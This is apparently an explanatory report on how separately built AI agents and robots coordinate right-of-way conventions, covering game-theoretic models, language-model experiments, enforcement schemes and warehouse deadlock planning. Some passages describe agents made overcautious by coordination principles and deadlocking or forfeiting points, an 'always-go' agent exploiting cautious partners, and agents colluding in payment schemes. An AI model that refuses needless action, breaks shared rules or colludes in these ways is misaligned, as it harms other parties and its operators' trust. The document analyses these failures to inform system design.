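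Some of the language-model results also support the second explanation. In Tiny Hanabi Fixed, players have to signal cards 1 and 2 with moves A and C. Nearly all the programs matched A with 1 and C with 2, and programs written by different models scored 9.53 out of 10 together. In Hint-Guess, where one player hints at a card by showing a similar one, text agents from different companies did about as well as people. Shared background knowledge can therefore replace an explicit agreement if it points to one answer.

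Two options can also stand out for different reasons, and agents may then choose differently. Hayler and colleagues offered pairs of agents a choice of levers. One lever paid slightly more than the others, and another had a big red arrow next to it. Claude Opus 4.5 chose the lever with the arrow in all six runs, while Gemini 3 Pro reliably chose the higher payment.

### Two cases from before modern machine learning

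On July 1, 2002, a Tupolev airliner and a DHL cargo Boeing were heading for the same point above Überlingen in southern Germany, at the same height. According to the German accident investigation bureau's 2004 report, the air traffic controller in Zurich told the Tupolev's crew to descend. Seconds later, the aircraft's collision-avoidance systems, which coordinate their advice by radio, instructed the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. The Boeing's crew followed the system, while the Tupolev's crew kept following the controller. Both aircraft descended and collided, killing all 71 people on board.

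The aircraft would probably have stayed apart if both crews had relied on the same source of instructions, whether the collision-avoidance system or the controller. If both had followed the system, one would have climbed and the other descended. If both had relied on the controller, the Tupolev would have descended while the Boeing, which had no instruction from him, stayed level. The accident had other causes, including the controller's late discovery that the aircraft were on a collision course, but the investigators also found that the regulations and manuals on the system were incomplete and partly contradictory. International rules now require pilots to follow the collision-avoidance system if its instructions conflict with the controller's.

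Incompatible rules can also cause harm gradually. In April 2011, the biologist Michael Eisen described on his blog how two Amazon booksellers were asking millions of dollars for *The Making of a Fly*, a textbook on fly development. One seller's software set its price at 0.9983 times the other's, while the second seller's software set its price at 1.270589 times the first's. The product of the two factors is 1.268, so each full round of updates raised both prices by about 27%.

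The sellers updated their prices roughly once a day. Ten rounds multiply a price by nearly 11, which took the more expensive copy from about $2.2 million on April 8 to $23,698,655.93 on April 18. Each rule made some sense alone. The first seller wanted to be slightly cheaper than its competitor. Eisen guessed that the second did not own the book and planned to buy it from the first if an order came in, so it needed a margin. Testing the first seller's rule against a copy of itself would not have revealed the problem, because when two sellers undercut each other by 0.17%, their prices only fall slowly. The combination of the two rules caused the runaway price, and an upper limit in either program would have stopped it.

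### Training that avoids arbitrary conventions

Agents trained separately may settle on different arbitrary conventions, so one remedy is to train them not to rely on such conventions. Hengyuan Hu and colleagues introduced one such method, other-play, in 2020. It randomises over the known symmetries of a task during training (Anwar, Pandian and colleagues, *Noisy Zero-Shot Coordination*, 2024). A symmetry is a relabelling that leaves the task unchanged, such as swapping "north" and "south" in the aisle.

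Under other-play, a robot that learns "northbound first" meets a partner with swapped labels half the time. The rule averages −1.5, so training moves away from it and towards behaviour that works whatever the labels are. In the aisle, the only such behaviour is random choice, which earns 0.29 at best. Other-play therefore avoids a bad mismatch but loses most of the value of a shared rule.

Separately trained agents coordinate much better when they differ in a way that affects the payoffs. Suppose going first is worth 5 to a loaded robot and 3 to an empty one, while the robot that waits gets 1. The pair earns 6 if the loaded robot goes first and 4 if the empty one does. Swapping "loaded" and "empty" would change the payoffs, so it isn't a symmetry. Every training run that finds the best solution will arrive at "loaded first", even at different firms. The rule still needs a tie-break for when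 both robots are loaded or both are empty.

The firms also have to agree on the task. Anwar and colleagues point out that such methods assume that all developers train on the same simulator and know that the others do too. If one firm's simulator gives loaded robots a higher payoff and another firm's does not, only the first firm's robots will learn "loaded first". Anwar and colleagues propose training each agent on a slightly inaccurate version of the task, with a partner whose version is inaccurate in a different way. They report that such agents can coordinate well with new partners. The developers no longer need the same simulator, but they still have to share a description of the possible tasks and the likely errors.

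### Training with varied partners

Agents can also learn to recognise a partner's convention and adapt to it. A developer trains a range of partners with different conventions, then trains one agent to work with all of them. According to *ConventionPlay* (Sriraman, Vasilaki and Loftin, 2026), an agent trained this way always defers to its partner, even if the partner could have switched to a better convention.

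Their method adds training partners that can adapt to some conventions but not all. An agent trained with this mixture learns to try the most valuable convention first, watch whether the partner follows, and give way if it doesn't. Sriraman and colleagues tested this in a repeated matching game, a game where agents meet at one of several landmarks, and a simulated assembly job. When some conventions were worth more than others, their agents scored 10 to 50% higher than agents trained with earlier methods if the partner could adapt, and up to 5% lower if the partner followed a fixed convention.

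The small loss comes from the probing. With a stubborn partner in the matching game, the new agents took three to six steps to give up, while most of the other methods took one to three. In that game a mismatch only wastes a turn. If the aisle robots probed by going first and jammed every time, each robot would lose 30 to 60 points over three to six attempts, as much as it earns in 15 to 30 smooth meetings. Probing also needs repeated contact with the same partner, and two robots from different firms may meet only once.

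Adaptable agents can also get in each other's way. In the assembly job, agents trained by earlier methods often deadlocked with adaptable partners because each kept waiting for the other to commit to a rule.

### Shared written principles

Language models can follow instructions in plain words, so developers could give them all the same general advice on how to coordinate. Hayler and colleagues wrote such advice, which tells an agent to avoid any action that relies on an arbitrary convention. To identify these actions, the agent checks whether a different signalling code would work equally well and whether the two players' roles could be swapped.

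In Cat and Dog, the researchers paired four models in all sixteen combinations and ran five games for each. Pairs of different models averaged 2.9 without the principles, but every combination scored exactly 5 with them, because Alice always removed the wall. Showing the models examples of good coordination from other games was less reliable than giving them the principles. Among the code agents, the principles raised the score with other models' programs from −0.51 to 4.46, while the self-play score fell from 9.75 to 5.50.

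The principles reduced the failure rate in six of the nine games for Grok 4.1 Fast and in five for GPT-5.2. They helped code agents much less outside Cat and Dog. In Narrow Tunnel, for instance, failures between programs written by different models fell from 17% to 11%, a change small enough to be due to chance.

The principles also made agents too cautious. In Ad-Hoc Conventions, players have ten rounds in which to develop a code, and Grok 4.1 Fast had been scoring about 96 points. With the principles, it gave up points to reveal the answer in every round and scored 50. In Tiny Hanabi Fixed, where the agents had agreed on a code without help, the score when different models played together fell from 9.53 to 7.10.

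The same effect occurred in Brittle Bridge, where the agents must settle who goes first. Grok 4.1 Fast's failure rate rose from 14% to 30%, as each agent waited for the other to step onto the bridge. Its average score still improved, from about −150 to −16. A single collapse in the 50 games would have pulled the average below −20, so the principles must have eliminated collapses and replaced them with deadlocks. Hayler and colleagues consider excess caution the lesser evil, which is reasonable where a collision would be dangerous.

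An automated search produced a shorter text, which advises agents to prefer actions that make sense under several of the partner's plausible interpretations. It improved Grok's results further and modestly improved results between different models. But in the aisle, waiting is the action that makes sense under most interpretations, so two robots that follow this advice may both wait.

General principles of this kind cannot replace a priority rule. "Northbound first" assigns roles that could just as well be swapped, so an agent that followed the principles strictly would have to reject it. The rule is useful because someone made an arbitrary choice and told everybody. The principles are better suited to situations that the published rule doesn't cover, where an agent has no good reason to expect its partner to share its convention.

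### Declaring a rule on meeting

Agents that can communicate could tell each other what they intend to do. Hammond and colleagues note that if agents have the same preferences, one can announce its action and the others can follow, since none of them gains by lying or deviating. But the aisle robots would each rather go first, so both may announce that they are going, and they then have to settle whose announcement counts.

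Declaring the rules they were trained on is safer for robots than declaring the action they prefer. Suppose a public register numbers each priority rule, and robots always use the highest-numbered rule that both were trained on. If robot A was trained on rules 1 and 3 and robot B on rules 1 and 2, both apply rule 1. The firms still have to share the register and the method of choosing from it, but they don't have to update all their fleets on the same day.

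If A receives B's list but A's list to B is lost, A may apply rule 1 while B treats A as a stranger. B should therefore wait whenever it has heard nothing, so that the worst result is a delay. The robots also have to define their terms the same way. If one robot measures "north" by compass and another by the building's floor plan, they could both declare "northbound first" and still disagree about which robot is northbound.

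Hammond and colleagues expect language models to prevent many failures by communicating, but not when the models must decide in a split second. They draw a similar lesson from the ambulance experiment, in which the drivers had no chance to say which convention they followed.

### Cross-play tests before release

None of these remedies is certain to work with a particular partner, so developers need to test agents together before they meet in public. Hammond and colleagues observe that developers currently build and test AI systems in isolation. A firm can start alone by training its own agent several times and pairing the resulting versions. If the versions clash, as Claude Opus 4.5's tunnel programs did, their behaviour depends on an arbitrary choice that an outsider could hardly guess.

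Gemini 3 Pro's programs passed this first test and still got stuck with other models' programs, so the next step is to test agents from different firms together, with each agent taking each role. Ten firms make 45 pairings, and when one firm updates its software, nine of those pairings need testing again. Firms that don't want to reveal their code could let a neutral laboratory run the tests.

The number of test meetings needed depends on how much disagreement the operators can accept. A rule starts to cause more jams than random choice when the disagreement rate reaches 9.2%. To be 95% confident that the rate is below that level, a tester needs 32 meetings with no disagreements. If the penalty for a jam is 100 instead of 10, the level drops to 0.17%, and the tester needs about 1,800 such meetings. The test meetings also have to resemble real ones, including near-simultaneous arrivals and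 faulty sensors.

A failed test shows that two agents' rules conflict, but not which firm should change its rule. Retraining a fleet costs money, and each firm would prefer the other to do it. If there is a published rule, the firm whose agents depart from it has to change its rule.

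## Why an agent would obey a rule that makes it wait

Two robots, A and B, may know the same rule and agree that it favours A, but B still has to stop while A drives past. B's reason to wait depends on what would happen if it went anyway. In the narrow aisle, going would cause a jam, so B does best to wait even if nobody enforces the rule. At a shared charging point, B would get its charge sooner by going ahead of its turn, so somebody has to give it a reason to obey.

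### When waiting stops paying

Changing one payoff in the aisle game turns the first situation into the second. Let *x* be what each robot gets if both go, which has been −10 so far. The robot without the right of way gets 1 by waiting and *x* by going, so it obeys as long as *x* is below 1. Suppose the operator widens the aisle just enough for two robots to squeeze past each other slowly, which raises *x* to 1.5.

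| | B goes | B waits |
|---|---|---|
| A goes | 1.5, 1.5 | 3, 1 |
| A waits | 1, 3 | 0, 0 |

A robot earns more by going now, whatever the other robot does. Both therefore go and earn 1.5 each, although they would average 2 over many meetings if they followed the rule. The carriers with their urgent labels had the same problem. If *x* rises above 2, the rule is no longer worth following, because both robots earn more by squeezing past each other than by letting one go first.

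Softer bumpers present safety engineers with a tradeoff. They reduce the damage from a collision, but if they reduce it enough, robots lose their reason to wait. The risk of starvation, in which a robot never gets its turn, also weakens that reason.

### The agent that always goes

Suppose one firm programs its robots to go in every meeting in the original aisle. Half the time the rule favours them, and they earn 3. In the other half, a partner that follows the rule without watching them also goes, so the two jam and each loses 10. A robot that always goes therefore averages −3.5, compared with 2 for one that obeys.

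Always going benefits a robot if its partners can tell in advance that it will not stop. A partner that has the right of way then gets 1 by giving way and −10 by insisting, so it gives way. The always-go robot gets 3 every time, and its partners get 1.

Other firms would have a reason to copy the policy, but its advantage would shrink as it spread, because two always-go robots jam when they meet. If a share *g* of all robots always go, each of them averages 3 − 13*g*. A robot that obeys the rule but gives way to always-go robots averages 2 − *g*. The two averages are equal when *g* is 1/12, so the policy would stop spreading once about 8% of robots used it.

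The always-go robot benefits from its partners' visible caution, because other robots can expect a fleet known for braking early to give way. *LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning with Representative Agents for Traffic Modeling* (2025) cites a study in which vehicle agents built on language models adopted conservative policies when they risked a collision. That is sensible in any single meeting, but a competitor that could recognise such vehicles could tell when to push ahead.

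Cautious robots could respond by refusing, with probability *r*, to yield when they have the right of way. Going out of turn then earns an average of 3(1 − *r*) − 10*r*, or 3 − 13*r*. Waiting earns 1, so it is better once *r* exceeds 2/13, or about 15%.

This works only if the other firm notices the refusals and changes its program. Otherwise each refusal just lowers the payoff of the robot with the right of way from 1 to −10. Preventing a violation raises that robot's payoff from 1 to 3, so one refusal has to prevent six violations to make up for the 11 points lost. If the penalty for a jam is 100, it has to prevent 51. Other fleets benefit without losing anything, so each would rather let someone else refuse. With cars or drones, a deliberate refusal could also injure bystanders.

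A safer way to refuse is to stop at the mouth of the aisle and stay there. If the other robot brakes for obstacles, both get 0, and the cautious robot gives up only 1 by refusing. But the offender now loses little when a violation fails, so cautious robots would have to block more than two thirds of violations to make them unprofitable. Each standoff also delays the robots behind.

### Taking turns

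Robots that meet repeatedly can threaten to stop cooperating instead. In the widened aisle, suppose two robots alternate who goes first until one of them breaks the arrangement, after which both always go. Let *δ* be the probability that they meet again after each meeting. A robot whose turn it is to wait expects 1 now, 3 at the next meeting, 1 at the one after, and so on. If it goes instead, it gets 1.5 now and 1.5 at every later meeting. Obeying pays better if

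(1 + 3*δ*)/(1 − *δ*²) > 1.5/(1 − *δ*),

which holds when *δ* is above 1/3. Under "northbound first", with headings that vary at random, the waiting robot cannot count on going first next time, and *δ* has to be above 1/2.

The threat fails between robots that are unlikely to meet again or that cannot recognise each other. Robots that take turns also have to keep track of whose turn it is, because a single lost record can make both try to go first. Alternation also ignores urgency, so a robot with an urgent load has to wait if it went first last time.

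Ending cooperation for good after one violation is also harsh when sensors make mistakes. In *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* (Akata, Schulz and colleagues, 2023), GPT-4 never cooperated again in a repeated prisoner's dilemma after its partner defected once. When told that the other player could make mistakes, it resumed cooperating in round 3. A designer could build in the same tolerance by ending the punishment after a few meetings.

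### Turn-taking by language models

GPT-4 also had trouble taking turns. Akata and colleagues had it play ten rounds of the battle of the sexes against a simple program that alternated between the two options, as people often do. GPT-4 kept choosing the option that favoured it, so it matched the program only every other round. Relabelling the options or changing the payoffs did not make it alternate.

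However, when the experimenters asked it to predict the program's next move, it was right from round 5 onwards, and from round 3 when it predicted as an observer rather than a player. It only began to alternate, from round 6, when they made it state a prediction before each of its own moves.

GPT-4 is out of date, and some later models coordinate better. In *FAIRGAME* (2025), Claude 3.5 Sonnet approached perfect coordination by the end of a repeated battle of the sexes, while GPT-4o coordinated moderately well and Llama 3.1 405B largely failed. But two agents can coordinate perfectly by always choosing the same player's favourite, which gives the other player the smaller payoff every time.

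*Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (2026) tests whether models can follow a particular pattern as well as settle on the same option. Two copies of Alibaba's Qwen 3.5-27B played at least 200 rounds of the battle of the sexes, and in all 20 runs they were choosing the same option by the end. In a second experiment, a prompt described a specific cooperative pattern, apparently turn-taking, and told each copy to expect the other to follow it. By the end of these games, the copies never followed the pattern, even when they predicted each other's moves before choosing. Predicting first had been enough for GPT-4 when it played against a program that alternated reliably. The Qwen copies always followed the pattern by the end when a planning procedure inferred the partner's strategy and simulated future rounds before each move. The experimenters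 had switched off the model's own reasoning in the simplest condition, so it may do better in ordinary use.

Small models may alternate between pressing on and giving way without taking turns. In *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026) had models play snowdrift, a game with the same structure as chicken. A player gets 5 for pressing on alone, 3 if both give way, 1 for giving way alone and 0 if neither does. Without messages, 583 of 600 pairs of Qwen 2.5 7B switched action in every round. But in 88% of these pairs, both players pressed on in one round and both gave way in the next. These players averaged 1.5 per round, half of what they would have earned by taking turns.

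A one-sentence message before each round made the agents' choices steadier and raised their payoffs. As payoffs rose, the agents shifted towards both giving way every time, which is a good outcome in snowdrift but would leave the aisle robots stuck.

Some newer models also do worse when players' preferences are opposed. GPT-5.6 Luna did very well in Sinishaw and colleagues' single-round games that reward choosing differently, but scored only 0.47 to 0.60 in the battle of the sexes and two social dilemmas, which is still well above the equilibrium baseline of 0.

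Agents that learn by trial and error can discover turn-taking without instructions. *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* (Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2022) mentions an earlier simulation in which agents learned to take turns cleaning a river. The agents could have divided the river into territories, but they settled on taking turns, as human players did.

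### Sanctions and exclusion

If two robots rarely meet, the site operator can punish violations instead. A robot gains 0.5 by going out of turn in the widened aisle. If the operator detects one violation in ten, a fine has to exceed 5 to remove the gain. A ban from the next three meetings would also work, because the robot would lose 6, but a ban from two would be too short. *A Review of Norms and Normative Multiagent Systems* also describes enforcement as offsetting what an agent gains by breaking a norm, and notes that it requires a process for detecting violations.

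The less often an operator detects violations, the larger the fine has to be, and the more a robot that followed the rule pays when a sensor error makes it appear to have broken it. Telling offenders what they did wrong also helps. *Punish and Voice*, which combines an experiment on people with a simulation, found that punishment increases cooperation when it comes with a signal of the norm. A fine with a notice naming the broken clause might therefore help a firm's engineers more than a fine alone.

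An agent that punishes others often loses something by doing so, and may therefore leave the punishing to someone else. Köster and colleagues avoided this problem by rewarding agents for punishing rule-breakers, and studied how the agents learned to enforce and obey rules. Eight agents at a time gathered berries worth 4 points each in a simulated world. One kind was poisonous and, after a delay of 100 time steps, cut the value of later berries to 1 point. In some populations a rule prohibited the poisonous berry. An agent that ate one changed colour, but only the other agents could see the change. Any agent could punish another, which took 35 points from the target. The punisher gained 15 points if the target had broken the rule and lost 20 if it had not.

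Without a rule, agents never learned to avoid the poisonous berry, because its effects came too late for them to identify the cause. With the rule, they first stopped punishing innocent agents, then became better at punishing offenders, and only then learned to avoid the berry. In the end, groups with the rule earned more than those without it, even after accounting for losses from punishment.

The researchers then added a "silly rule" that prohibited a harmless berry. Early in training, groups with this added rule broke the rules more often, which gave them more practice at punishing. In the middle of training, they avoided the poison better and earned more than groups with only the useful rule. After correcting for multiple comparisons, Köster and colleagues found a clear advantage in earnings in only two of the ten periods they compared.

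"Northbound first" is arbitrary too, but it isn't silly in this sense, because the robots benefit directly from sharing it. The experiment suggests that minor rules could give learning agents useful practice in enforcement, but agents programmed to enforce rules don't need that practice. The simulation also marked every offender correctly and rewarded agents for punishing them. Robots from rival firms would have neither reliable marking nor rewards unless somebody provided them.

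### Credits earned by yielding

A credit scheme gives an agent something in return for waiting. In a "karma" scheme, each agent holds credits that it cannot buy or sell. When agents want the same thing, they bid credits for it. The highest bidder goes first and gives up the credits it bid, which the scheme divides among all the agents.

*Dynamic Resource Allocation with Karma* (Elokda, Bolognani and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with cars at a junction. Two cars have 9 credits each. The first is in a hurry and bids 6, while the second bids 2. The first car goes first and has 3 credits left. Cars at other junctions are spending credits at the same time, and all the spent credits are shared out equally, which gives each car 3. The first car now has 6 credits and the second has 12, so the second can outbid others when it is in a hurry. American food banks already use a similar system to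 bid for donated food.

Elokda and colleagues tested the idea on 400 people in groups of 20. In each of 50 rounds, participants met in random pairs and privately learned how urgent the round was for them. For half of the participants, winning was worth 1 or 5 points with equal probability. For the rest, it was worth 9 points a quarter of the time and 1 point otherwise. About 90% of participants did better than they would have under random allocation, and most of the others had stopped taking part. The most common mistake was to bid too much when little was at stake, but people whose bids missed the theoretical optimum by an average of three or four credits still gained.

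The comparison with random allocation is also relevant to turn-taking, since turn-taking ignores urgency too. But the experiment gave the resource to the winner automatically. A robot in the widened aisle could lose the bidding and go anyway, so credits need a gate or a sanction to enforce the result.

Credits are also worthless to an agent that will not come back. *A self-contained karma economy for the dynamic allocation of common resources* (2022) points out that their value comes from future access, so users have to ration them, which makes users' behaviour hard to predict. The designer also has to choose a payment rule and a way to break ties between equal bids. *A Vision for Trustworthy, Fair, and Efficient Socio-Technical Control using Karma Economies* (2025) describes a version for resources that several users can share, in which all the winners pay the lowest winning bid.

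### Payments that reward honesty

Agents have a reason to exaggerate under a rule that favours the more urgent one, because they can claim to be in a hurry without penalty. Zlotkin and Rosenschein give the example of two cars at a junction. Each can tell from the other's lane where it is going, but not how much the other values getting there quickly. They compare two mechanisms in which agents declare this value, and find that the stricter one is more stable but less efficient than the more tolerant one.

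Another solution comes from the economist William Vickrey, who in 1961 analysed auctions in which the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. Suppose two delivery agents, A and B, reach a loading bay at the same time. Going first would save 8 in late fees for A and 5 for B. Each sends the bay's operator a sealed report of what going first is worth to it. The agent that reports the higher value goes first and pays the operator the value the other reported. The payoffs below are the late fees saved minus the payment.

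| Reports | Goes first | A's payoff | B's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both honest: A 8, B 5 | A, paying 5 | 3 | 0 |
| A overstates: A 20, B 5 | A, paying 5 | 3 | 0 |
| A understates: A 4, B 5 | B, paying 4 | 0 | 1 |
| B overstates: A 8, B 10 | B, paying 8 | 0 | −3 |

An agent's own report determines whether it wins, but the other agent's report sets the price. An agent wants to win whenever going first is worth more to it than that price, and an honest report makes it win in exactly those cases. If the winner paid its own report instead, A would do better to report 6, just enough to beat B's 5, and the reports would no longer show how urgent each delivery was.

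The money must not go to the agent that waits. If it did, B could raise its report from 5 to 7, still lose, and collect 7 instead of 5. But an operator that keeps the money has a reason to invent rival reports or leave the bay crowded. The two agents could also collude, with B reporting 0 and sharing A's savings later. When an owner can afford high reports every day, its agents may always go first, which is one reason to use credits instead of money. But with credits, the second-price rule no longer guarantees honest reports, because a credit's worth depends on what the agent expects to need later.

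### What outsiders need to see

An operator can enforce a rule only if it knows which agent broke it. A banned firm can escape the ban if it can register its robots under new names, and a firm that opens extra accounts can collect extra starting credits. Requiring a deposit for each new name would help, but to match the three-meeting ban, the firm would have to forfeit at least 6 whenever it abandoned a name.

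However, if robots openly display their firms' names, rivals can tell which ones are likely to brake. The operator could prevent rivals from singling out cautious fleets by issuing tags that only it can decode. But the robots could then no longer recognise each other, so the operator would have to track whose turn it is.

The operator also needs logs like those that would explain a robotaxi standoff. Each owner could alter its own robot's log, so the operator needs a second record, such as one from a sensor in the aisle. These logs could reveal firms' routes and volumes, so firms have reason to want monitoring that preserves privacy, which Hammond and colleagues list as a direction for research.

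A single violation is weak evidence of cheating, because a sensor error can look the same, but repeated violations are stronger evidence. Suppose an honest fleet goes out of turn by mistake in 1% of the meetings in which it should wait, and a cheating fleet goes out of turn in 10%. If the operator checks 100 such meetings per fleet and investigates any fleet with five or more violations, it will investigate an honest fleet about 0.3% of the time and catch the cheating one about 98% of the time. A fleet that cheats in only 2% of meetings would usually avoid investigation, but it would also gain little.

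A person or company also has to be accountable for the agent. The agents in the berry experiment learned from punishment, but a fine has no effect on a robot whose program ignores it, so the penalty has to reach someone who can change the program. The owner, the developer and the operator may each blame another. Hammond and colleagues count this diffusion of accountability among the ethical problems of multi-agent systems. A warehouse can avoid much of this dispute by admitting only robots backed by a named company that has agreed in advance to pay fines and to withdraw a robot on request.

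## Right of way in warehouses, fleets and airspace

In a busy warehouse, a robot that is waiting for one robot may be blocking another. Chandra and colleagues note that an encounter at a doorway or crossing typically involves two to four robots, but that several encounters can happen at once. If these encounters are linked, a rule that settles each pair correctly can still jam the whole warehouse.

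### Four robots in a ring

Suppose four one-way aisles form a small square, with a crossing at each corner that holds one robot. A robot in a crossing keeps it, and any robot that needs to enter waits until the crossing is empty. Robots A, B, C and D each stand in a crossing and need to move to the next one.

```
A → B
↑   ↓
D ← C
```

Robot A waits for B, B for C, C for D, and D for A. Unlike in the case of the four cars that each yielded to the right, the rules here clearly settle which robot in each pair goes first, and every robot obeys them. But each robot with the right of way over one robot must wait for another, so none can move.

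If one crossing were empty, the robot behind it could move up, which would free a crossing for the next robot. Limiting the square to three robots would therefore prevent the jam. Four robots could also move at the same time, but each would have to start before it saw the one ahead leave, and a robot that failed to start would cause a collision.

Like the standoff between the four cars, rings become much more common as traffic grows.

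In 1971 the computer scientist Edward Coffman and colleagues listed four conditions that must all hold for a deadlock to occur. Only one agent can use a resource at a time, agents keep what they have while they wait for more, nobody can take it from them, and the agents form a circle in which each waits for something the next one holds. Two robots can never share the same spot, so designers have to break one of the other three conditions. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Deadlock Handling among Autonomous Mobile Robots* (Müller, 2025) distinguishes preventing deadlocks by design, avoiding them during operation, and detecting and clearing them after they occur.

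### Planning in order of priority

Under prioritised planning, a central computer ranks the robots and plans their paths one at a time. The top-ranked robot gets its fastest path. Each later robot gets the fastest path that avoids the paths already fixed.

The ranking can determine whether the planner finds any solution. For example, a corridor of five cells in a row is closed at both ends and has a bay beside cell 4 where one robot can stand aside. Robot A has to get from cell 1 to cell 5, and robot B from cell 5 to cell 1. Each second, a robot can move one cell or wait. A robot may enter a cell just as the other leaves it, but the two cannot swap cells. If A plans first, it drives straight through, and B can wait in the bay while A passes.

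| Second | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | cell 1 | cell 5 |
| 1 | cell 2 | cell 4 |
| 2 | cell 3 | bay |
| 3 | cell 4 | bay |
| 4 | cell 5 | cell 4 |
| 5 | cell 5 | cell 3 |
| 6 | cell 5 | cell 2 |
| 7 | cell 5 | cell 1 |

If B plans first, it also drives straight through. A can reach the bay only through cell 4, but B is coming the other way and meets A before A gets there. A has nowhere else to stand aside, so the planner finds no path for A.

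If the bay is beside cell 3 instead, both planning orders fail. When A plans first, both robots need two seconds to reach cell 3, so B cannot get into the bay in time. The corridor is now symmetrical, so planning B first fails in the same way. The robots could pass each other if A waited in cell 1 for one second, because B would then reach the bay just before A needed cell 3. Prioritised planning misses this solution because a robot that plans first never waits for one that plans later.

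When the planner does find paths for all the robots, they won't collide as long as they keep to the timetable. The planner always succeeds if each robot has a route that avoids every other robot's starting point and destination, and it uses these routes. Each robot can then wait at its starting point until those ranked above it have finished. A warehouse with parking spaces off the aisles can meet this condition, but the closed corridor cannot.

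If one ranking fails, the planner can try another, but ten robots have more than 3.6 million possible rankings. Bonetti, Proia and colleagues (2025), in *A Traffic Management System for Large and Heterogeneous Vehicles*, warn that sensitivity to the ranking can become critical in dense traffic. Their system builds on conflict-based search, which has no fixed ranking. The planner gives every robot its fastest path and looks for a conflict, such as robots A and B both being in cell 3 after two seconds. It then considers two alternatives, keeping either A or B out of the cell at that moment, and repeats the process for any remaining conflicts. In the corridor with the central bay, it eventually finds the solution where one robot waits briefly. However, each conflict can double the number of alternatives, so the search may take too long in a crowded building.

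### Priority inheritance

A high-priority robot can get stuck behind a low-priority one. Suppose robot A has the highest priority, B medium and C low. C is blocking A and could move into a crossing, but B needs the same crossing and outranks C. If B goes first and more medium-priority robots follow it, A has to wait for all of them.

Under priority inheritance, a blocking robot temporarily takes on the priority of the robot it blocks. C, which is blocking A, therefore outranks B, moves into the crossing and lets A through. If another robot is in C's way, that robot inherits A's priority too, and so on until one of them finds a free cell. If the last robot in the chain has nowhere to go, A has to try another direction or wait.

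The same method can release the ring of four. A pushes B, B pushes C, and C pushes D, which can move into the crossing A is leaving. All four then move at once, which requires software that can start them together and detect if one fails to move.

Keisuke Okumura and colleagues proved in 2022 that every robot eventually reaches its destination under a version of this method if each robot's priority rises until it arrives and any two neighbouring cells lie on a loop of at least three cells. A dead-end aisle breaks the loop condition, because a robot at the closed end has no room to get out of the way. The proof doesn't guarantee that all the robots will be at their destinations at the same time, since one that has arrived may have to move again to let another pass.

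*From Real-Time Planning to Reliable Execution* (Cao, 2026) reports that planners of this type can handle tens of thousands of agents within seconds, but they treat each agent as a point. A forklift needs more room, especially when it turns. When Cao made the planners check exactly whether the robots' outlines would overlap, even the fastest planners often ran out of time with relatively few robots. A quicker check, which looks up the map points that each movement covers, avoided most of this loss in performance.

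### One-way aisles and reserved zones

One-way aisles prevent head-on meetings like the one between the two robots in the narrow aisle, but robots have to drive further. A robot that has just missed its shelf in a 40-metre aisle may have to drive about 80 metres to come round again. The designer also has to make sure that robots can still reach every shelf. Rings can still form, as in the drawing, where all four aisles are one-way.

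Bonetti and colleagues ran fleets of automated guided vehicles (driverless transport vehicles that follow set routes) for about ten hours per test. Twenty vehicles had one deadlock in a large layout with mostly one-way lanes, while ten vehicles had four in a medium-sized layout with narrow two-way corridors. But each vehicle in the one-way layout had more than three times as much floor space, so lane direction may explain only part of the difference.

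With zone reservation, a robot needs permission from a controller before it enters an aisle or crossing. Two robots cannot collide there if the controller never admits both and each obeys its decision. Robots can still deadlock in a ring, where each holds a valid reservation for its own crossing while it waits for the next robot's crossing. To prevent this, a robot has to reserve every zone up to the next place where it can stop without blocking anyone, and wait outside until it can reserve them all.

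Reserving too much space can slow the whole fleet. When Bonetti and colleagues increased the distance each vehicle reserved ahead of it from 6 to 10 seconds of travel, throughput fell from 208 to 199 tasks an hour with five vehicles in a small layout, and from 283 to 276 with ten vehicles in a medium-sized one. With the longer reservation, a vehicle that slowed down for an obstacle kept more of the path closed to the others. In the one-way layout, the change made almost no difference.

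Planning further ahead is useful in corridors, however. Their system normally plans at least 30 seconds ahead, but when a vehicle is in a narrow corridor, it extends the plan until the vehicle is out. In a simplified version of the system, removing this extension increased deadlocks from 5 to 17 in the small layout and from 7 to 26 in the medium-sized one, and reduced throughput by 8% and 11% respectively. Before a robot enters a corridor, it should therefore know that it can get out, even if it doesn't reserve the whole route.

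### Raising priority with waiting time

A robot that needs several free zones at once may wait a long time while other robots enter them first. At a single aisle where loaded robots always go first, an empty robot will wait indefinitely if each loaded robot takes ten seconds to pass and a new one arrives every ten seconds.

One remedy is to raise a robot's priority while it waits. For example, loaded robots might start with 60 points and empty ones with 0, with each gaining a point per second and the robot with the most points going next. An empty robot would then outrank any loaded robot that arrives more than a minute after it. If two loaded robots are already waiting when an empty one arrives, six more arrive during the next minute, and no other empty robots are waiting, the empty robot waits at most 90 seconds, including up to ten seconds for a robot already in the aisle.

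This guarantee holds only if the aisle stays usable and a limited number of robots arrive during that minute. The points also have to keep rising, because if they stopped at 50, a new loaded robot would always rank higher and starvation would return. Longer queues weaken the priority for loaded robots, because a one-minute head start matters little when every robot waits ten minutes.

### Finding a traffic rule for a given layout

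Designers could also work out a site's traffic rules in advance, so that the robots need no central planner. In their 1995 paper on social laws, Shoham and Tennenholtz called a law useful if it lets every agent get between any two of a set of important states, whatever the other agents do within the law. They proved that finding such a law is, in general, NP-complete. This means a computer can check a proposed law quickly, but nobody knows a method for finding one that stays fast on all large problems, and most computer scientists doubt that such a method exists.

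The result applies to the hardest cases, so a designer may still find a good law for a particular building. Regular layouts are easier. Shoham and Tennenholtz themselves designed laws for a grid.

In *On Computing Universal Plans for Partially Observable Multi-Agent Path Finding*, Zhu and Lin (2024) used a computer to search for plans that would work from every possible starting position on small grids. Each robot knew the map and its own destination, saw other robots only within a certain distance, and could not send messages. On a 6 by 6 grid, with sensors that reached two cells, the search took 7.5 seconds for two robots and more than four hours for three.

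They then looked for traffic rules on an empty 6 by 6 map with two robots, which have 1,260 possible pairs of destinations. A traffic rule told both robots what to do whenever they saw each other. The program found a workable rule for all 1,260 pairs when the rule could depend on where the robots were on the map. But it found none for any pair when the rule could depend only on what a robot observed relative to itself, as when a driver looks left and right at a crossroads, even if the robots' sensors covered the whole map.

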